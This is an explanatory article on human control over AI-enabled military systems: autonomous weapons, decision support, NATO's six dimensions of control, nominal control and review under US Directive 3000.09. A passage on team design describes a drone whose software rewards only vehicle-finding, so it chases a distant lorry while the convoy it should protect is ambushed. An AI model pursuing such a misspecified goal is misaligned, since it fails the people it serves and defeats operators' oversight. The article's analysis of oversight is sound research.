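# Human operator roles and meaningful control in AI-enabled military systems

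## What the human role in military AI is, and why it is disputed

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify targets, guide weapons, forecast supplies and handle paperwork. People keep a formal role in nearly all of this work, but that role varies greatly between systems. One officer chooses a target herself, another approves a target that software has proposed, and a third only sets the area where a weapon will later find its own target. All three could truthfully report that a human was in control. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about which of these roles gives a human enough control, and about who is responsible for the result when control is insufficient.

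### Weapons, advice and office work

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that the Geneva Conventions charge with protecting people in armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention (ICRC, *Frequently asked questions*). A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if its crew picks the target and fires. A weapon can also qualify without containing any AI (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

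The sensor-fused artillery shell is a good example, and armies had it well before the current AI boom. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do, explains how the shell operates in a 2013 memo to diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. A commander sets a search area shortly before firing. Over that area, the shell's sensors look for an object that fits a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell homes in on the first match. Nobody picks the specific vehicle. Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines, so the safety of the shot depends on what else is in the search area. Article 36 reserved the label "fully autonomous" for weapons that nobody had yet deployed, but the shell meets the ICRC's definition.

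A decision support system leaves the formal decision to a person. It turns satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts or phone signals into an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. Israel's Lavender is a much-discussed example. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, gives a second-hand account of Lavender generating tens of thousands of potential human targets at the start of the Gaza war, which operators then authorised for attack. The ICRC ranks decision support among the most widespread military uses of AI, but most of the debate has been about autonomous weapons, according to Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025).

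Further from the fighting, militaries use software to help manage supply chains and schedule equipment maintenance. For example, a program might forecast which trucks in a depot will need new gearboxes next month, and a supply officer uses the forecast to decide what to order. Similar programs help military doctors sort patients and contracting officers compare bids. Nobody launches an attack based on the output of these programs, so the rules on attacks mostly do not apply to them. The person's job is to catch errors that would waste money, strand a convoy or harm a patient.

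A system can move from one of these groups to another. The ICRC warns that a software update or a change of doctrine can turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one. In September 2026, the chair of the United Nations expert group on such weapons put on record that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Similarly, a targeting program that passes its recommendations straight to a weapon, with no person in between, is no longer just a support tool.

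### Who decides what

Several people make decisions that shape each shot from the sensor-fused shell. The designer decides which heat pattern counts as a tank. A tester judges whether the sensor distinguishes tanks from tractors reliably enough, and establishes in which weather and terrain this has been checked. A legal adviser judges whether forces could use the weapon lawfully at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the treaty to carry out this legal review for every new weapon. The commander decides where the search area lies and whether to fire. The operator carries out the shot and, if the weapon allows it, decides whether to break off the attack.

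Much of the human role in military AI is decided years before any battle. In a note for a 2026 briefing listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute identifies procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. The ICRC wants developers to build interfaces that let users challenge a system's output. If the specification leaves this out, even a skilled operator cannot add it in the field.

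### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the operator's role in terms of the control loop, a concept from engineering. A person in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop watches the system and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, no one can intervene during the action.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, accept that the image is clear but think it oversimplifies. Live supervision is often unavailable. An enemy may jam the link, a missile may arrive faster than a person can react, or one operator may have more machines than they can follow. Control then has to be exercised beforehand, by setting limits on where, when and how the system may act and conditions under which it must abort.

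A person's place in the loop also does not show how much control they have. Article 36 gave delegates the example of an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That operator is in the loop by any definition but decides nothing. A commander who fires a sensor-fused shell is out of the loop from the moment of launch. Yet if the search area is small and fixed and the flight is short, she can know what else is there, weigh the danger to civilians and decide not to fire. She has more control than the operator because she has information and can act on it.

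With decision support, problems start earlier, because software narrows the choices before a person sees them. In a hypothetical case, a program scans 4,000 buildings and shows an analyst the 12 that score highest. She approves or rejects each one, so she is in the loop for every strike, but she never sees the other 3,988 and did not set the threshold. If the program left out a report that a school has moved into one of the 12, she won't learn of it from her screen, however carefully she reviews it. She may also rely too heavily on the score. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence casts doubt on it, and the ICRC says it is especially pronounced under pressure. The ICRC uses the phrase "human rubber stamp" for someone who attacks solely on the basis of a system's output. When several programs use one another's output, an early mistake can spread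 through the whole plan.

Human staffs have always filtered what reaches a commander, who could not study 4,000 buildings herself, so narrowing is not a fault in itself. But she can ask her staff why a building is on the list. The ICRC warns that with machine learning, a user may find it difficult or impossible to learn how the system got from its data to its answer.

### Three rules and one warehouse

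International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, determines which questions the person is supposed to answer. A hypothetical case illustrates the three rules that matter most here. Software has ranked buildings near a front line and listed a warehouse at the edge of a town first, as a probable ammunition store. A commander must decide whether to bomb it.

The principle of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. The software has found a pattern of lorries at night with soldiers' phones close by. The commander has to judge whether the pattern indicates stored ammunition, since an aid agency storing flour under army escort might produce the same one. She also has to judge whether the answer still holds today, because the score is based on last week's images and the same building can be a lawful target one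 week and a protected civilian object the next.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage she anticipates. Suppose the ammunition is real and eleven people live next door. A program can estimate how many of them the blast would reach, and some states already computerise such estimates. But no formula determines whether destroying the shells justifies those deaths, and legal scholars and state institutions disagree even about what should count as harm and what as advantage. Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy, concludes that deciding this takes a moral judgement.

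Precautions in attack require the commander to do what is feasible to spare civilians. That could mean sending a drone over again to confirm what the warehouse holds, using a smaller bomb, or striking when the neighbours are out. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that commanders must exhaust these precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. The commander should not be asking whether eleven deaths are acceptable while she could still avoid them. Software may help at this stage, and the ICRC suggests tools that recognise civilians and alert forces to their presence. In its view, such tools can inform the legal decision, but a human has to make it, using all the information reasonably available.

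A commander using an autonomous weapon still has to make all of these judgements, but she has to make them earlier, before launch, and for everything in the search area that the sensors might identify as a target. The larger the area and the longer the time window, the less she can know about what she is deciding, which is why Article 36 put so much weight on both.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

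Whether a machine could make such judgements was already in dispute when the phrase appeared. A 2011 British Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft said that only a small technical step separated an aircraft that reports targets from one that fires on the evidence of its own sensors. The note considered this entirely legal, provided someone could show that the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly, but conceded that distinction and proportionality would be particularly hard for a machine. But in March 2013 a minister assured parliament that weapons would always operate under human control.

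Article 36 replied to both in *Killer Robots*. It argued that a bare promise of control commits a government to very little, since a human would set some parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. It also rejected the idea that proportionality is a problem for software to solve. In its view, the law has force because people who could break it choose to comply, and a machine makes no such choice. It asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and named some minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

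In November 2013, Article 36 presented the phrase "meaningful human control" in Geneva to the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The phrase spread quickly and became less precise. Writing for Article 36, Moyes noted in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) that different actors were using it in different ways. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, attributes part of the confusion to people leaving off the words "over individual attacks". Without them, the phrase could mean control over the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. A ship's captain who decides when to switch on an automatic anti-missile gun controls the weapon in one sense, but does not choose what it shoots at. Human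 Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) interprets the phrase as control over the critical functions, which it takes to be selecting and engaging targets.

The word "meaningful" does not clarify much either. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, treat it mainly as a sign that the concept still needs a shared definition, and they see an advantage in starting from a concept that many states and campaigners broadly accept. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* also plays down the adjective, since "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement can refer to the same idea. It emphasizes informed action, meaning that a person must know enough to decide whether the attack is lawful.

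Some governments consider the wording important. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) describes "meaningful human control" as a term coined by people who wanted autonomous weapons banned, which may explain part of the resistance to it. The United States prefers to speak of appropriate levels of human judgment. According to the Lieber Institute, US negotiators argue that no single threshold suits both a defensive system shooting down drones and a munition searching for targets in a city, and that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters. Opposing states want a binding standard. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed only to keep talking for up to two years, without settling whether new rules would be binding, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

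### Law, ethics and military performance

The dispute over terms reflects different reasons for wanting human control. Boardman and McNeish, drawing on earlier work by Boulanin and colleagues, list the usual reasons as legal compliance, ethical acceptability, and the safety and efficiency of operations. These reasons often support the same kind of control, but not always.

The legal reason for human control is that, to aim a weapon at a military objective and limit its effects, the user must be able to foresee those effects with reasonable certainty. If a system is too opaque for the user to foresee its effects, the ICRC holds that the user lacks control over them and that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. A simple, predictable weapon used on an empty stretch of sea might meet this requirement without human supervision.

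The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because of the risk of unlawful attacks and partly because it finds such weapons ethically unacceptable. Better sensors would address only the first objection. Someone who cares only about the number of civilians killed would not be persuaded by the ethical objection, and would want to compare the machine's error rate with the soldier's.

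Military performance can be a reason for or against having a human in the process. Commanders want weapons that do what they intended, and a person may catch a mistake before it kills an ally. But a person also takes time, and according to the Lieber Institute's essay, a rigid rule could keep operators in constant manual mode and slow them down against fast-moving threats. British researchers therefore distinguish meaningful human control, which serves the legal and ethical aims, from effective human control, which serves the system's performance and the military result.

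None of these reasons supports nominal human control, where a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame, and lacks the time, understanding or power to change what happens. That person looks the same on an organisation chart as someone with real control, so a NATO team has broken control down into six dimensions, including freedom of choice and the ability to predict what the system will do.

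## How defence research bodies define human control

A small community of defence scientists developed the six dimensions. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the Ministry of Defence, and TNO, a Dutch institute for applied science, does similar work for the Dutch armed forces. NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) brings experts from such bodies together in temporary teams. Its Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel set up an exploratory team on human control, HFM-ET-178, which drew up the dimensions. A research group, HFM-330, then spent four years working out how to build control into real systems.

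The same researchers appear throughout this work. Van Diggelen, a senior researcher at TNO, chairs several of the NATO groups on the subject. Boardman and McNeish thank 15 members of HFM-330 from seven countries, including Boardman himself and van Diggelen. The similar definitions of control from Dstl, TNO and NATO researchers are therefore closer to one community's view than to three independent findings. The definition is also not binding, and Boardman and McNeish state that their paper does not represent British defence policy.

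These researchers wanted a definition that engineers could use. Boardman and McNeish collected the terms used for the human role, such as "participation", "supervision", "judgment" and "agency", and the adjectives attached to them, such as "sufficient" and "substantive". They also cite the legal scholar Kwik, who complains, as several states do, that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous to make good policy or law. Such ambiguity is also a problem for a company building a fire-control console, which cannot test whether the operator's role is "substantive".

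### A working description

HFM-330's working description is that humans have control when they can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, now or later.

The group defined control as an ability, so an officer who watches a system work correctly and never intervenes can still have control. She may also exercise her influence a day before the system is used, by limiting what it can do. Because the group wrote "humans" in the plural, a designer, a commander and an operator might hold control together even if none of them holds it alone.

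Boardman and his colleague Butcher had described control as influence that enables "the best possible operational outcomes". HFM-330 dropped "best possible" and added the prevention of unwanted effects. Suppose a stop button halts every patrol robot in a unit and delays the mission by an hour. One could argue that pressing it was a failure of control under the earlier wording, since the mission went worse than it might have. But if the button prevents a robot from shooting a farmer, it clearly gives its user control under the later wording.

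### The six dimensions

HFM-ET-178 treated every dimension as a matter of degree, and a person's position on each can change from minute to minute.

Freedom of choice is the degree to which a user can choose from all available courses of action. An air-defence officer has a lot of it if she can fire, wait, radio a warning, jam a drone's signal or ask for a second opinion, but little if her console offers only "approve" and "reject". She also loses most of her choice, whatever options her console offers, if her superiors expect her to follow the software unless she can prove it wrong.

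The team listed the ability to affect the system's behaviour separately because someone may be free to choose but unable to carry out the choice. Suppose the operator of a munition that circles over an area looking for radars learns that one of them belongs to a civilian airport and decides to call off the attack. She can affect what the munition does if a working data link carries her command, or if she confined it beforehand to an area that excludes the airport. If the enemy has jammed the link and she set no limits, she cannot stop the attack.

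HFM-330's draft requirements for new systems include enough time for the operator to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict what the system will do, decide, and act. If those steps take forty seconds and a rocket will land in thirty, she doesn't have enough time, even though she could press the button before it lands. Extra information can make this worse because she also has to read it.

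Understanding the situation means having an accurate enough picture of the world in which the system is acting. A commander about to send an armed robot into a tunnel needs to know whether civilians are sheltering there. If the robot will lose radio contact underground, she also needs a good idea of who might enter during the next hour, because HFM-330's draft covers the period when a system will act without supervision. If yesterday's patrol found the tunnel empty but a family moved in overnight, she doesn't understand the situation, however confident she is.

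Understanding the system means knowing what state the machine is in and what its output is based on. The team included the source and quality of the information and the reasons for a recommendation. Suppose a screen labels a vehicle hostile. The operator understands the system well if she can see that the label depends on a single blurred thermal image and that the second sensor has failed, even if she doesn't know the mathematics of the neural network. She would learn very little from a bare "hostile, 92%", partly because she may not know what the 92% measures.

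The ability to predict means being able to anticipate what the machine will do next, including in conditions its user has not yet seen. A supervisor who knows that a driverless supply truck loses track of the road's edge in snow can predict its behaviour fairly well and keep it off snowy routes. If engineers then retrain its software, her earlier experience may mislead her. Boardman and McNeish want forces to review a system's behaviour throughout its service, especially after it is retrained or moved to a new environment.

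### Meaningful, effective and nominal control

Boardman and Butcher distinguish meaningful control, which has legal and ethical aims, from effective control, which has military ones. These aims can conflict. Suppose a base uses an automatic gun against rockets, and in trials the gun stops 95 out of 100 by itself but only 80 when an officer must confirm each shot. On these figures alone, the base should remove the officer, but keeping her might be justified if medical helicopters fly nearby, even though fifteen more rockets would get through. A trial that counts only rockets would not measure that benefit. Conversely, a commander with excellent information and reliable weapons could attack a hospital very efficiently. Having all six dimensions of control would not make her attack lawful, but it would mean that she could be held responsible for it.

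Nominal control entered the discussion more recently, in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish link it to the "moral crumple zone", a term from a 2019 paper by the researcher M. Elish. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure and so protects the machine and the organisation that built or bought it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers.

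For example, an operator might have to clear 200 alerts an hour, or one every 18 seconds. She approves one that turns out to be a bus. An inquiry that relies only on the log, which shows her name, the time and the word "approved", will blame her. Investigators using the six dimensions would also ask what she could see in the time she had, whether she had any option besides approval, and who decided that one person could handle 200 alerts an hour. Boardman and McNeish argue that people with little or no agency could not be responsible for what the system does.

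Human control can become nominal without anyone planning it. An operator might have had real control when the post received ten alerts an hour, then lost it as the number of alerts rose and staffing stayed the same.

### Control over the life of a system

NATO released HFM-330's final report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The report's main conclusion is that control is a property of people, machines and organisations working together, and that they must maintain it throughout the system's life. A designer therefore cannot provide it by adding an approval button.

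NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* distinguishes real-time control from control exercised beforehand, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control. It offers 17 possible methods for securing control, including design guidelines, measures of situational awareness and training for organisations. Nordic Defence Sector, a trade publication, reports that the group sees no universal solution and hopes the methods will form the basis for further research. A ministry therefore could not simply adopt them as a standard.

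The group also presented a "holistic bowtie model", which connects the operator to the machine, the organisation, society and the wider environment. Several people from HFM-330 had already published a version of it in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). The model helps show how methods at different levels affect each other. For instance, new training for operators may achieve little if the organisation also doubles their workload. The model does not specify how much training would be enough.

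A grid by Verdiesen and colleagues, originally designed for autonomous weapons, is easier to apply. It divides oversight into three periods and three layers. The governance layer covers laws, policies and command. The socio-technical layer covers the people who use the system and their working practices, and the engineering layer covers the machine itself. Boardman and McNeish filled in the grid with examples for military AI in general, some of which appear here.

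| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal weapons review; national AI policy | Rules of engagement; legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of whether the policy worked |
| Socio-technical | Training; division of tasks between people and machines | Operating procedures; records of who is responsible for what | Incident analysis; reports of failure or misuse |
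| Engineering | Testing; analysis of how the system could fail | Limits for the specific mission; new tests after retraining | Data from use, for training later versions |

Suppose a surveillance drone keeps labelling ambulances as army lorries. Engineers can retrain it with more pictures of ambulances. Until then, a commander can require a second person to check every lorry it reports near a hospital, and a ministry can forbid units to use the drone's labels for strikes. Looking only at the drone operator would miss most of these remedies. Armed forces already have many such controls. The Netherlands, for example, has mission mandates, rules of engagement and damage assessments after a strike.

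Filling in every cell of the grid does not prove that anyone has control. A force could complete the legal review, write the procedures and collect the incident reports, and still give its operator only three seconds to decide. As more people share responsibility, it may also become harder to tell who is responsible for what.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether control over design matters more than control during use. Boardman and McNeish cite Umbrello's argument that control over design is more stringent, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system is behaving as it is. But a designer doesn't know who will be near the target when the system is used years later. Boardman and McNeish say that control exercised beforehand is meaningful only if it allows for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that might arise, which requires someone to foresee them.

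### Designing the team

*Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), a TNO position paper, treats the people and machines that will do a job as a single system to be developed, with its own mission objectives. The AI part needs goals consistent with those objectives and enough knowledge of the world to reason about the effects of its actions. For example, if the mission is to protect a convoy but a drone's software rewards it only for finding vehicles, the drone may follow a distant lorry while the convoy drives into an ambush. The operator could correct the drone each time, but better goals would make those corrections unnecessary.

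In *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI based systems*, Van Diggelen (2019) contrasted this collective perspective with a techno-centric one, in which the solution is to program human values into the machine. A team design pattern is a reusable outline of which tasks people and machines each do, who supervises whom, and when work passes from one to the other.

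A machine can propose each action for a person to decide on, act within limits under a person's supervision, or handle routine cases and pass difficult ones to a person. Each pattern has a typical weakness that designers can look for before the system is built. Handing over difficult cases, for instance, only works if the machine can detect which cases are difficult. If it classifies a school bus as a troop carrier with high confidence, it will not refer the case to a person.

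Patterns show the choices, but the designer still has to judge which division of work gives people enough control. The six dimensions can help with that judgement.

### A warship and a swarm

A warship in a narrow strait might detect 20 drones and ten small boats heading towards it from five kilometres away. The drones, flying at 50 metres a second, would arrive in 100 seconds, and the boats, travelling at 20 metres a second, would arrive in 250. Some of the boats may carry explosives, and others may carry fishing crews racing for harbour.

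Under the first design, the software tracks everything and recommends shots, and an officer must approve each one. If she deals with the drones first, she has 5 seconds for each. That leaves 150 seconds for the boats, or 15 seconds each, ignoring the time the guns need.

Under the second design, the captain sets limits before the ship enters the strait. For the next 30 minutes, the system may fire at drones and fast boats that come within three kilometres on a course towards the ship, except in a zone where people usually fish. The officer watches and can order the system to stop. Existing air defences work in a similar way. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes automated systems that complete an engagement by themselves, but only within narrow limits that a human set in advance.

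| Dimension | Approval of each shot | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | She can refuse any shot, but has little chance to consider a warning or another target | The captain has many options beforehand, including another route; during the attack the officer can only let the system run or stop it |
| Ability to affect the system | High for each shot, since nothing fires without her | High beforehand, through limits on area, time and target; crude during the attack, since stopping the system exposes the ship |
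| Time | 5 seconds per drone and 15 per boat | Hours to set the limits; almost none to correct a single shot |
| Understanding of the situation | Current information, but on 30 contacts at once | A forecast, which fails if the fishing fleet has moved |
| Understanding of the system | She needs to see why it flagged each contact, with hardly any time to look | The captain can study test results and sensor faults beforehand, but a sensor may fail later |
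| Ability to predict | Fairly easy, since she predicts the effect of one shot | Harder, since the captain must predict 30 minutes of behaviour against an enemy who may try to confuse the sensors |

The approval design gives the officer more formal control, because she decides on every shot, but the shortage of time weakens almost every other aspect of that control. She is allowed to inspect the camera image of every boat, but cannot do so in 15 seconds while the next contact is waiting. Her control is nominal if she ends up approving whatever the software recommends.

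The captain who sets limits in advance has time to think, but she has to anticipate what might happen. If a fishing boat leaves the usual zone and speeds towards the warship to escape the drones, it fits the description of a target. The captain can reduce this risk by shortening the period or shrinking the area, but she gives up some protection.

A mixed design would do better than either. The captain could let the system engage the drones within preset limits, since drones have nobody on board, and require the officer's approval to engage the boats. The officer would then have 250 seconds for ten boats, or 25 seconds each instead of 15, giving her more time for the decisions where a mistake is most likely to kill a civilian. The captain would still have to consider whether the software could mistake a light aircraft for a drone.

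The captain's forecast is more likely to hold in the open ocean than in a busy peacetime harbour, where even 25 seconds for each boat may be far too little.

### How much control is enough

The dimensions help to compare designs, but they don't give a pass mark. Nobody can work out from them whether 25 seconds is enough.

HFM-330 had this problem when it drafted requirements that a ministry could write into a contract. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand, decide and act. Others require "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding. The brackets mark blanks for each project to fill after its own analysis. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as an unambiguous statement that someone can test or measure. Most of the drafts do not yet meet that definition because their blanks are unfilled.

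A project team could work out a threshold for the warship by testing crews in a simulator. Suppose crews wrongly approve one fishing boat in ten as a target when they have 15 seconds, and one in fifty when they have 25. The experiment would show how much the extra ten seconds reduce errors. However accurate the measurements, the navy would still have to decide whether one in fifty is acceptable, which depends on the danger to the ship and the value it places on the fishermen's lives.

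Some dimensions are easier to measure than others. A tester can time an operator with a stopwatch. To measure understanding of the situation, researchers who study pilots have long frozen a simulation, blanked the screens and asked where the other aircraft are. A tester could check understanding of a system by hiding a sensor fault and seeing whether the operator notices, and could check prediction by asking the operator what the machine will do next. Freedom of choice is harder to measure, because an operator might have ten options of which nine are useless, so counting them doesn't work.

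To validate such a measure, researchers would have to show that operators with higher scores prevent more bad outcomes, under realistic workloads and with systems other than the one used to develop the test. NATO's researchers do not yet seem to have a measure of human control that meets this standard. The HFM-377 symposium, which had 180 participants from 28 countries, ended with a call to develop robust evaluation metrics, according to its summary, NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*. Boardman and McNeish also say that methods need significant further work.

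Even with good measures for all six dimensions, an assessor would still have to combine them. Suppose each dimension gets a score from 0 to 1, and an operator scores 1 on everything except time, where she scores 0. Her average is a high 0.83, but she cannot affect anything. Using the lowest score would avoid that mistake, but it would give the captain with preset limits a very low score for time during the attack and ignore the hours she spent preparing. An assessor has to choose which period to examine before the scores mean much.

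She also has to choose whom to examine. On the warship, the captain had the time, the officer had the current picture, and an engineer on shore understood the software best. Together they may have all six dimensions, though none of them does alone, and HFM-330's plural "humans" allows for this. But if the engineer knows that sun glare causes errors in the boat detector and never tells the captain, adding up their knowledge overstates their control. Shared control depends on the right information reaching the person who can act on it in time.

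Boardman and McNeish raise two further difficulties that they leave for later work. People may control each system separately but lose control of the combination, for example when one ship's software fires on tracks that another ship's software supplied. Control may also become inadequate within hours if the enemy changes tactics or the command structure changes, and someone would then have to reassess it quickly in the middle of an operation.

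Allies may also set different thresholds. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making its members' machines work together but has not settled who has authority over them. If two navies share one defensive system's sensors and weapons, but only one navy lets it fire within preset limits, they need to know before any drones arrive whose rule applies. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before it fields a shared system. A navy could easily encode a 30-minute limit or a ban on firing at crewed boats, but it would need an agreed way to measure "sufficient understanding" before it could encode that.

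## What United States policy and doctrine require

The United States leaves most thresholds for human control open. Its main policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, lists questions that the armed services must answer about a weapon and names the officials who must accept the answers. It sets no minimum decision time or required accuracy. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Because it is internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The Trump administration now calls the department the Department of War, and recent documents use both names.

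### The human judgment clause

The central clause requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This wording is broad, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate". The requirement concerns what the weapon's design allows, so a weapon could meet it even if a hurried commander uses very little judgment. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the judgment can also come from the commander who sets a search area hours before the weapon finds anything in it. A separate clause requires commanders to use the weapon with appropriate care, within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

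Some of the directive's surrounding requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators the system's status, which actions they have to take and which the machine will take, and must provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules resemble two of the NATO team's six dimensions, understanding the system and being able to affect it. The directive has much less on how much time operators need. Its definition of a supervised weapon implies some time to intervene, since the operator must be able to stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, but it gives no figure.

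### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. As in the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets by itself. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which can attack without an operator's approval but can be overridden or stopped by one. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

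A "specific" group might be one column of enemy tanks. All tanks of a certain model are a class, and choosing a class does not count as selecting the target. On this reading, the sensor-fused shell could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. If a commander fires it at a column that a scout is watching, and times the shot so that nothing else is under the sensors, she has arguably selected the target and the shell is semi-autonomous. The shell is autonomous if she fires it at a valley where tanks might turn up, because the shell then selects the target.

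The two definitions are not fully consistent, because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its users intend it to do. A munition might be able to find its own targets even though the Army promises to use it only on targets that an operator has picked. The directive exempts such a weapon from the special review for autonomous weapons, provided the Army does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

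That review goes to three of the department's most senior officials. Several kinds of system don't need it, as the table shows.

| System | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Operator | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a staffed base or crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle from a sudden or mass attack, used against equipment | Weapon; operator can stop it | No |
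| Supervised autonomous weapon defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, used against equipment | Weapon; operator can stop it | No |
| Autonomous system using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer | Weapon | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Weapon | Before development and again before fielding |

A warship whose captain lets its guns fire at incoming drones within preset limits would qualify for an exemption, since an officer can stop the guns. Speedboats might count as materiel too, even with fishermen on board. The directive takes its definition of "materiel" from a separate military dictionary and makes no explicit exception for crewed targets.

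The directive does not exempt autonomous weapons designed to attack people, which the ICRC wants banned. But it does not forbid them either, and the three officials could approve them.

### Testing and training

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic tests, whether or not they need the senior review. The tests must include an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. After a weapon enters service, the department must test software changes to check that they have not weakened critical safety features, and must watch for changes in the environment that call for new tests.

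The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment with the system. They must also periodically review whether training and doctrine enable operators and commanders to understand the system's capabilities and limits under realistic conditions.

The directive calls for the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission's aims. It explicitly rejects avoiding all risk by never attacking. It lets the people who review each weapon decide what level is acceptable.

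### One munition goes through the review

Suppose the Army owns a small munition that circles over a battlefield and sends back video. An operator picks out a missile launcher on her screen, and the munition dives on it. This is a semi-autonomous weapon. The enemy then jams the video link, so the Army wants software that lets the munition find and attack launchers without her.

The Army first has to check whether the change needs a senior review. It does, even though the airframe and the warhead are years old. The new mode is autonomous, and no earlier approval covers it. The munition attacks launchers deep in enemy territory, so the exemptions for defending bases and vehicles don't apply, and its warhead rules out the exemption for non-lethal force.

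The Army sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development can begin. A working group of lawyers, testers and policy staff supports them.

At this stage the officials are mostly reviewing a design and plans. They must verify that the design lets a commander exercise judgment, so the Army shows them a planning screen where the commander draws the search area and sets a 20-minute limit. They ask how the design accounts for non-targets such as fuel tankers, which look like launchers from above. They check the protection against hackers, the test plan and the plans for following the department's ethical principles for AI. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary legal review.

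The Army then builds the software and tests it. Suppose the munition makes 200 test flights over launchers, decoys and tankers, under jamming, and mistakenly dives on a tanker four times, an error rate of 2 per cent. No rule sets a maximum rate. This one might be tolerable over a desert that civilians have left, but not beside a motorway. The engineers retrain the software on more pictures of tankers, and the testers check that the new version still has its other safety features.

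The Army needs a second approval before it can field the munition. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official, and the other two officials stay the same. They now require evidence rather than the plans they accepted earlier. The Army must have demonstrated that the controls, doctrine and training let people exercise judgment, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the munition if it starts to behave in unintended ways. It also needs a completed legal review and a way to monitor changes in how and where the munition operates.

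A commander can then use the system as approved. If the Army later wants it to hunt supply lorries in a city, the targets and surroundings have probably changed enough to require two more approvals. The directive requires them when the system or its use differs "substantially" from what the officials approved, and leaves the meaning of that word to judgment.

In cases of urgent military need, any one of the four officials involved can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. Under a waiver, the human judgment clause and the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply, but senior people from outside the Army no longer have to check that work.

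### Targeting software falls outside

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed drones. A headquarters program that sends planners a ranked list of buildings would normally be excluded because it does not fire weapons, although its output may determine which buildings a pilot bombs.

Similar software can fall under the directive if it is part of a weapon. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions that point out possible targets to an operator. Such a function has to go through the directive's tests if engineers build it into an armed drone, but probably doesn't if they put it on a server at headquarters.

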